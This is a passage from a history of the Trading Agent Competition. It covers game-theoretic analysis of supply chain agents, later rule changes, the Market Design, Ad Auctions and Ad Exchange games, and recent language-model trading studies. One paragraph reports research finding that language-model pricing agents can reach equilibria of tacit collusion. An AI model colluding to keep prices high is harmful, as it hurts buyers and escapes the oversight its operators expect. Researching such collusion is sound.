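To isolate the effect, the Michigan team used empirical game-theoretic analysis, which estimates the payoffs of a complex game by simulation and then finds the equilibria of the estimated game. The supply chain game has too many possible strategies to analyse in full, so the team restricted it to a single decision and made variants of Deep Maize that differed only in that decision. An aggressive agent ordered large quantities on day 0, while a baseline agent treated day 0 like any other day. Some games also included a preemptive agent.

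They then simulated every combination. The six agents have the same options and face the same market, so only the number of aggressive agents matters. Without a preemptor there are seven combinations, from no aggressive agents to six, and the team ran at least 30 games of each.

Thirty games is a small sample when profits depend so heavily on demand. A combination that got several high-demand games would look better than it was. The researchers estimated how each combination's profit rose with demand, then calculated its average profit over the full range of demand that the rules generate. They found that range by simulating only the demand for 200,000 games, which would have taken 22.8 years to play. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) report in their survey, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, that this adjustment reduced the amount of simulation needed by up to half.

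The last step was to look for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by switching alone. Without preemption, the only equilibrium in which each agent keeps to one strategy had four aggressive agents and two baseline ones. If all six agents instead choose at random with the same probability, in equilibrium each is aggressive with probability 0.82 and loses $9.59 million on average.

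Agents end up there because an agent can raise its own profit by becoming aggressive, at the others' expense. Each additional aggressive agent lowered the six agents' combined profit by $20.9 million on average. When the switch raises that agent's own profit, the other five together must lose more than the combined drop.

With a preemptor in the game, there were two such equilibria. In one, the other agents play aggressively with probability 0.03 and earn $5.92 million each. In the second, they do so with probability 0.99 and earn $7.01 million each. Preemption also reduces how much an agent can gain by switching strategy, whatever mix the others play, from as much as $10.6 million to at most $0.97 million.

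Estelle and colleagues examined whether an agent would choose to preempt despite the damage to its standing with suppliers. They added preemption as a third option for all six agents, which made 28 combinations, and found four stable ones, with between one and three preemptors each. This is stronger evidence than the tournament provided that preemption raised profits for the whole field. But it comes from games among versions of one team's agent, and RedAgent's success suggests that an agent with a more flexible way of buying would fare differently.

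### The failed repair of 2004

The organisers did not want the game to depend so heavily on day-0 orders, because this distracted entrants from problems such as scheduling a factory and setting prices, and made results depend on the random order in which suppliers handled requests. For 2004 they changed the pricing formula, divided the PC market into segments with separate demand, and introduced storage costs. Day-0 orders stayed very high in the qualifying round, so the organisers raised storage costs fivefold. *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, by Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman, found that day-0 orders were still 14% higher than in 2003, excluding games in which an agent blocked them.

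To test whether the entrants had failed to adjust, the researchers let each of six Deep Maize variants multiply its usual day-0 order by 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 1.5. They looked for stable combinations at five levels of storage cost, from zero to 200% of the stock's value a year. They ran 2670 games over six months, which covered only about 10% of the possible combinations.

Higher storage costs reduced early buying, but not nearly enough. At the level used in the final, about 100% a year, the agents' stable day-0 orders took up roughly a third to a half of suppliers' total capacity for the game. Entrants were therefore largely right to keep buying early, although they bought somewhat more than the highest estimate.

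The researchers then asked whether any storage cost could have reduced the share below about 22%, a level they still considered too high. Extending the trend suggested that a cost of 320% a year would be enough. In simulations at that cost, the share was still 30% to 37%, and agents almost always lost money. The search could have missed other equilibria, but the result gave the organisers little reason to raise storage costs again. Wellman and colleagues describe a 2006 paper by the same three researchers on this question as the first explicit work in empirical mechanism design. This method uses simulated games to predict how players will respond to a change in the rules.

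Blocking returned in the 2004 final. Deep Maize's old trick no longer worked because the new pricing formula made partial deliveries very expensive, but an agent called FreeAgent found another. It bought most of its CPUs cheaply on day 0, like everyone else, and blocked only motherboards, memory and disks. A CPU accounts for about half the cost of a PC's parts, so the savings on CPUs meant FreeAgent could afford to pay more for the other parts later. It paid 88% of the base price for those parts on average, while its two closest rivals paid 71% and 61%.

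The agents that coped best placed large backup orders the next day, when most capacity was free again. Botticelli, from Brown University, declined its early offers and sat out most of the game. Deep Maize and SouthamptonSCM each finished with more than 12,000 unsold CPUs, largely because they couldn't get matching parts. FreeAgent won with an average profit of $10.28 million, against $8.65 million for Mr.UMBC and $6.52 million for UMTac-04. Blocking helps explain why the bottom three did so badly, but the order of the top three depended more on selling. The top three sold similar numbers of PCs, and FreeAgent got the highest prices, partly by selling when demand was high and rivals had little stock.

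John Collins led a deeper revision for 2005. Suppliers now held back about half of their future capacity for later customers, and they charged more to agents that often turned down offers. The organisers also set average demand too low for all six factories to run at full capacity, so an agent that just kept its factory busy would be left with unsold PCs. Price wars still broke out early in the 2005 tournament, until the agents that always produced at full capacity were eliminated. After that, day-0 buying was no longer the main issue. Deep Maize, which could finally use its forecasts, won in 2008 and 2009.

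### Ranking agents that never met

Once the rush was under control, the same method could help answer the more general question of how good the agents were. A tournament ranks each agent against the rivals it meets, and the travel game had already shown how much the choice of rivals can matter. From 2005, teams could place their agents in a public repository, so researchers could try combinations that no tournament had produced. *Performance Evaluation Methods for the Trading Agent Competition* (Borghetti and Sodomka, 2006) proposed testing agents under controlled market conditions. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* (Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2007) controlled the opponents instead, and judged agents by how they did against rivals playing an equilibrium.

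The researchers began with six agents from 2005. Six players choosing among six agents can form 462 combinations, so they simplified the game by making players choose in pairs, which left 56. The study still required more than 12,000 games, each using seven processors for an hour.

In the 2005 equilibrium, PhantAgent, which had been eliminated in the semifinals, was the most common choice, with a probability of 40%, while the tournament's winner, TacTex, had only 11%. The researchers then found an equilibrium for the 2006 agents and ranked eleven agents from both years by how much a player would lose by switching to each of them. The 2006 versions of TacTex and PhantAgent tied for first place with the version of Deep Maize that played in the 2006 semifinals. Michigan had replaced that version before the final, apparently with a worse one, since switching to the replacement would cost a player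 $0.95 million.

The study also gives better evidence of progress than a comparison of winning scores. Under the 2005 rules, in a market where the 2005 agents were in equilibrium with one another, a player would have gained between $4.2 million and $5.3 million by switching to one of the three best 2006 agents.

TacTex's 2005 version came last of the eleven, probably partly because of the method used to compare them. In the tournament TacTex had adapted from one game to the next, but the version in the repository couldn't. Choosing in pairs also meant that every agent faced at least one copy of itself, and all the agents did badly against their own copies. Their designers had little reason to prepare for that, since a tournament game never includes two copies of the same entry. Jordan and colleagues acknowledged both problems, and had not checked that the simplification to pairs was accurate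 for this game.

### Where the method stands now

Empirical game-theoretic analysis began outside the travel and supply chain games. Wellman and colleagues trace the first published example to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, which also concerned supply chains. But the competition drove much of the later work at Michigan because it supplied complicated games and strategies written by outsiders. Researchers have since applied the method to financial markets, computer security and poker.

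The computation it requires still grows very quickly. With six interchangeable players, going from six strategies to twenty increases the number of strategy combinations from 462 to 177,100. Researchers can simulate only some of these and must estimate the rest. The survey cites a 2025 proposal by Shao and colleagues for estimating the missing payoffs cautiously, so that the data support the equilibria found. Too few simulations can also produce equilibria that don't exist in the real game.

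A more basic difficulty is that an equilibrium among a few strategies may no longer hold when another is added. In the 2003 study, for example, every stable combination included a preemptor once preemption was an option. Adding strategies doesn't always bring the analysis closer to an equilibrium of the full game. Wellman and colleagues give a two-player game with four strategies in which the most a player could gain by leaving the current equilibrium rises from 3 to 4 to 5 as the analyst adds strategies, and falls to zero only with the last one.

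Programs can now search for the missing strategies. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that finds an equilibrium among the current strategies and then trains a neural network to do as well as possible against it. The program adds the new strategy to the set, simulates the additional combinations, and repeats the process. It can also train against opponents other than the equilibrium. Training against the equilibrium can produce strategies that do well against it but poorly against other opponents. According to the survey, nobody yet knows which opponents are best to train against in a given game.

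Recent work has extended the method to agents that learn or use language. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether pricing programs would keep prices high without an agreement if their owners chose strategies rationally. They tested language models and two trial-and-error learning methods in markets with two sellers. When the sellers had equal costs, each kind of program had at least one equilibrium with collusion. When costs differed, rational choice greatly reduced collusion among programs using Q-learning, one of the two learning methods. Earlier research that gave both sellers the same settings had found that collusion persisted. *Game of Phones* (2026) applies the approach to language models playing phone scammers and people who try to waste the scammers' time. It estimates payoffs from simulated conversations and uses the equilibrium as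 a benchmark for the models' choice of tactics.

Most studies still reduce a game to a table of strategies and payoffs, which leaves out the order of moves and what each player knew at the time. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) builds on an approach that keeps this information in a game tree, so researchers can use stricter definitions of equilibrium. Even in simpler games, simulation still takes a lot of computation. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026), each strategy is a complete plan for attacking or defending a computer network. Finding the equilibrium of the estimated game takes almost no computation, but 20 attack strategies and 20 defense strategies make 400 pairs, and each pair needs its own set of simulated games.

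## Markets run by agents, advertising auctions and later competitions

In the travel and supply chain games, the organisers set the rules of the market and the entrants wrote the traders. In the Market Design game, first played in July 2007, the organisers supplied the buyers and sellers, and each entrant wrote a specialist, a program that runs a market and sets its rules and fees. The game is also called CAT, which is TAC backwards and short for catallactics, the science of exchange.

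Researchers at the City University of New York and the universities of Liverpool, Southampton and Essex designed the TAC Market Design Game. *What the 2007 TAC Market Design Game Tells Us* (Niu, Cai and colleagues, 2009) gives two reasons for creating it. Researchers had been testing market rules in separate simulations, which made the results hard to compare. They had also studied one market at a time, although real exchanges compete with each other for traders.

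### What a specialist decides

Each trader chooses one market a day. Some choose at random, while others usually return to the market where they have earned the most and occasionally try another. Traders also differ in how they bid. The simplest make random offers that can't lose them money, and the most sophisticated use past trades to estimate which offer has the highest expected profit.

The specialist decides which offers to accept, when to match them, which buyer to pair with which seller, and what price to set between their two offers. Suppose two buyers offer $120 and $95, and two sellers ask $80 and $105. Most specialists in 2007 would pair the $120 buyer with the $80 seller and leave the other two without a trade. At a price of $100, that buyer and seller each gain $20. To make more trades, a specialist can pair the $120 buyer with the $105 seller and the $95 buyer with the $80 seller.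 Everyone then trades, but each trader gains only $7.50 if the price is halfway between the offers.

The specialist also sets five fees. Four are charges for registering with the market, getting information about its trades, placing an offer and completing a trade, and the fifth is a percentage of the trader's profit. The rules define profit as the gap between the trader's offer and the final price. *Overview of CAT* (Cai, Gerding and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which a buyer offers $90, a seller asks $80, and they trade at $86. The fees are $2 per offer, $5 per trade and 10% of profit, so the buyer pays $7.40 and the seller $7.60. Both lose money, since the buyer gained only $4 from the trade and the seller $6. Traders that learn from experience would soon avoid such a market.

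A specialist's score for a day is the average of three numbers:

daily score = (profit share + market share + success rate) / 3

A specialist's profit share is its share of all the specialists' profits that day, and its market share is its share of all the traders. Its success rate is the proportion of the offers it accepted that led to a trade. A specialist with 20% of the profits, 15% of the traders and a success rate of 90% scores (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.90) / 3, or about 0.42. The success rate usually contributes the most to the score, because the specialists divide the profits and the traders among themselves but can all have a success rate of 100%. The organisers counted only the days between a secret start and a secret end, so that specialists couldn't plan around the first and last days of the game.

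### Which markets attracted the right traders

Ten teams entered in 2007, and IAMwildCAT from the University of Southampton won. The tournament was weak evidence, though. Each game took about eight hours, and technical problems left time for only two games over three days. Two entrants missed some of the games, and the organisers banned several others from parts of the games, mostly for announcing invalid fees.

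Niu and colleagues therefore ran ten more games with the eight specialists they could get to work. Each game lasted 500 days and had 400 traders, and this time every day counted toward the score.

| Specialist | Place in 2007 | Average score in the experiment | Place in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAMwildCAT | 1 | 240 | 6 |
| PSUCAT | 2 | 209 | 4 |
| jackaroo | 4 | 183 | 3 |
| CrocodileAgent | 3 | 180 | 8 |
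| TacTex | 9 | 167 | did not enter |
| MANX | 10 | 140 | 2 |
| PersianCat | 6 | 129 | 1 |
| Mertacor | 8 | 100 | 5 |

IAMwildCAT's lead over PSUCAT, from Pennsylvania State University, is much larger than the variation in either entrant's scores. The order of jackaroo and CrocodileAgent could easily be due to luck. TacTex and MANX did better than they had in the tournament, largely because they could now play every game.

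A market's score depended heavily on which traders it kept. Economists call buyers and sellers intra-marginal if they would trade at the price where supply equals demand, and extra-marginal if they would not. Intra-marginal traders are easy to match, and their trades create the profits that a specialist can take a share of. At the start of the experiment, about half of the buyers in every market were intra-marginal.

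PersianCat, from Shiraz University, charged 100% of traders' profits throughout the game. The fee applied only to the gap between offer and price, so traders could still gain a little by offering less than the good was worth to them. But intra-marginal traders could earn more elsewhere, and they left quickly. Mertacor lost intra-marginal traders too, because it paired them with extra-marginal traders to increase the number of trades, which reduced their profits, as in the example with four traders above. It also ignored unmatched offers without cancelling them, so traders couldn't replace them.

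IAMwildCAT charged nothing until about day 85, when it introduced a registration fee. The fee mostly drove away extra-marginal traders, who paid to enter but seldom traded. IAMwildCAT also made the most profitable matches early in each day and tried to increase the number of trades only after most intra-marginal traders had finished. Its success rate reached almost 100% after day 150, although the market's efficiency fell by 5%.

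Copying a successful rival's fees worked less well. MANX, from the University of Michigan, copied fees this way and scored well early on, when all the markets had similar traders. Later the traders differed between markets, and a fee that suited those in one market could drive away those in another.

### Weaknesses of the 2007 winners

Niu and colleagues also played the specialists against each other in pairs, repeating each contest ten times. On average daily score, PersianCat narrowly beat IAMwildCAT by 0.62 to 0.61, IAMwildCAT beat PSUCAT by 0.72 to 0.57, and PSUCAT beat PersianCat by 0.74 to 0.52. The first margin is too small to mean much alone, but the results suggest that how well a specialist did depended on its opponents. PersianCat went on to win in 2008 and jackaroo in 2009, though Niu and colleagues did not know how much the designers had changed these specialists.

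A more serious weakness appeared when they added MetroCat, a simple specialist they had written. It beat all eight entries one-on-one, including IAMwildCAT by 0.71 to 0.59. The organisers had included MetroCat in the software they gave to the 2007 entrants.

MetroCat accepted an offer only if past trading suggested that it would probably find a match. It charged no registration or information fees, so extra-marginal traders stayed even though it rejected most of their offers. They raised its market share, and the rejected offers didn't count against its success rate. This advantage came partly from the scoring rules, which gave a market credit for traders who rarely traded. MetroCat's success supports careful filtering of offers, but it doesn't show that an exchange outside the competition would benefit from keeping such traders.

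The experiments also used a narrow mix of traders. Two of the four bidding methods accounted for 360 of the 400 traders, and a different mix might have favoured other rules.

### Bidding for places beside search results

The Ad Auctions game, introduced in 2009, put entrants back in the role of traders. Patrick Jordan and Wellman designed it around sponsored search, where advertisers bid to appear beside a search engine's results. Companies were already bidding in such auctions every day, so Jordan and Wellman expected the game's lessons to be easier to apply than those of the earlier games (*Designing an Ad Auctions Game for the Trading Agent Competition*).

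A 2006 contest had given entrants a real Microsoft advertising campaign to manage for 24 hours. Jordan and Wellman preferred a simulation because researchers could repeat it and see everything that had happened. They left out parts of the business they had no good model for, such as designing the web page a customer reaches after clicking. Entrants also didn't have to search for profitable keywords, which is a large part of real campaigns.

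Eight advertisers compete over 60 simulated days, each lasting ten seconds. They sell televisions, DVD players and audio equipment from three manufacturers, nine products in all. A search can name a manufacturer, a type of product, both or neither, which makes 16 possible queries. For each query, an advertiser submits a bid per click, chooses a general ad or one for a specific product, and can set a daily spending limit.

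The search engine shows up to five ads, ranked by

score = bid × (click probability)^χ

The number χ determines how much the ranking favours ads that people are likely to click. The server announces it at the start of each game. If χ is 0, only the bids matter. Suppose χ is 0.5, advertiser A bids $0.40 with a click probability of 0.25, and advertiser B bids $0.30 with a click probability of 0.49. A scores 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 and B scores 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21, so B comes first despite its lower bid. For each click, B pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place, which is 0.20 / 0.7, or about $0.29.

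This is a generalised second-price auction. The search company Overture introduced first-price auctions in 1997, in which winners paid their own bids. Bidders kept changing their bids to avoid paying more than necessary, which made prices unstable. The second-price rule reduces this problem, but bidding exactly what a click is worth isn't always the best strategy.

Users look at the ads from the top down. They may click on one, buy the product or go on to the next ad, and they stop once they buy something. An advertiser earns $10 for an ordinary sale and more for products from the manufacturer it specialises in. More specific searches are more likely to lead to a purchase. Some users are only gathering information and never buy, but their clicks cost the advertiser just as much.

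A capacity rule connects the 16 auctions. If an advertiser has sold n products over five days and its capacity is c, then once n exceeds c, every further click is less likely to lead to a sale. The rule multiplies the chance of a sale by

0.995^(n − c)

If one click in five normally leads to a $10 sale, a click is worth $2. When the advertiser is 100 sales over capacity, the multiplier is about 0.61 and the click is worth $1.21. Selling more televisions today therefore makes clicks on DVD ads less valuable, and can do the same for all clicks over the next four days. Jordan and Wellman chose this gradual penalty because they thought most real advertising budgets were flexible limits that advertisers set to guard against a surge in unprofitable clicks.

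### How TacTex worked out what its rivals had done

For each query, advertisers see their own results but learn only which ad each rival used and the ad's average position. An advertiser considering a higher bid therefore has little idea what a better position would cost or how many clicks it would bring.

TacTex, the University of Texas agent that won the first tournament, reconstructed much of the missing information. It started with each ad's average position, as Pardoe, Chakraborty and Stone describe in *TacTex09*. This average is the sum of the ad's positions divided by the number of times it appeared. On one day of the 2009 finals, the average for a rival called UMTac09 was about 2.71857, which is 1903/700. TacTex could infer that the ad had probably appeared 700 times, a number the server had not disclosed.

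The denominator can be smaller than the number of times an ad appeared, because the fraction may have been reduced to lower terms. Another rival's average came out as 572/359, but its ad had appeared 718 times, twice the denominator. TacTex therefore tried different multiples of the denominator, together with possible rankings of the bids and possible orders in which advertisers had reached their spending limits. It kept the combinations that matched all the reported averages, and usually found an answer within its limit of 300 milliseconds. The method depended on the server reporting the averages to many decimal places, so it would fail if a search engine rounded them.

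TacTex then estimated how many users were interested in each product and how close they were to buying. It predicted its rivals' next bids and estimated hidden settings, such as the probability that a user goes on to the next ad, by finding the values that best explained past results. It also gathered information by placing bids with very low spending limits. One such bid in the 2009 finals ended after a single click.

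From these estimates, TacTex calculated how many clicks and sales a bid would probably bring. It divided its capacity among the remaining days of the game, then divided each day's share among the 16 queries, because the capacity rule meant it could not choose the best bid for each query separately. It repeated this process every day as new reports arrived.

### The association and the later games

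The Association for Trading Agent Research, a non-profit organisation, oversees the competitions and an annual workshop on trading agents. Ketter and Symeonidis (2012) report in *Competitive Benchmarking* that the tournaments had attracted more than 350 entries by 2012, though they count from 2000 in one place and from 2002 in another. Many entries came from teams that returned year after year, and more than 30 teams had regularly used the games to test their strategies.

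Few economists took part, which was a serious limitation for a competition about markets. Ketter and Symeonidis, who both held posts in the organisation, acknowledged that only teams with strong programming skills had been able to compete, which discouraged researchers from other fields.

They hoped that a new game, Power TAC, would solve the problem. Its agents act as electricity brokers, who attract customers by offering tariffs and buy electricity a day ahead in wholesale double auctions. A cheap tariff can win many customers but lose money if wholesale prices rise, so brokers have to plan their tariffs and purchases together. Ketter and Symeonidis rated Power TAC the most complex of the games and the easiest to apply to real markets. But Ketter had helped design it, and they rated it before its official launch in Valencia in June 2012.

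The Ad Exchange game followed in 2014. Its agents represent advertising networks, which sign contracts to show an advertiser's message to a certain number of people in a target group. They have to buy enough chances to show the ad, each of which is auctioned when a user opens a web page. Agents also bid for information about the users. The highest bidder learns the relevant characteristics of every user, the second-highest learns those of 90%, and the third-highest learns those of 81%.

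Tao, Wu and Chen (2015), in *TAC AdX'14*, explain how an agent's reputation affects its income. An agent that delivers everything it promised gets the full price of the contract, but one that delivers half gets only about 22%, and its reputation score falls from 1 to about 0.69. In most contract auctions, the winner is the agent with the highest reputation relative to the price it asks. To beat a rival that has a reputation of 1 and asks $100, the agent that delivered half would have to ask less than $69. The organisers assigned 36% of contracts at random so that agents with good reputations couldn't win everything.

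The first winner was ANL, by Tao and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which made 1.592 times the runner-up's total profit. ANL estimated the general level of prices instead of modelling each rival individually, which TacTex had done in the earlier advertising game. It also tried to keep its reputation high. It usually aimed for the second or third level of user information, because competition could make the top level too expensive.

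The travel game ended in 2006, while the supply chain, Market Design and Ad Auctions games were still running in 2012. Power TAC was still active around 2020, when *The Multi-Agent Programming Contest* (Ahlbrecht, Dix and colleagues, 2020) listed it among related competitions.

Language-model agents that trade for people have to find out what those people want, whereas each agent in the travel game received its clients' preferences as exact numbers. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six of the AI company's offices each brought a book to give away and talked for about five minutes with its language model, Claude, about what they liked to read. Agents running on Claude then negotiated swaps for them. The participants also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, where random guessing would get 50%. The agents traded well, and the market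 fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented.
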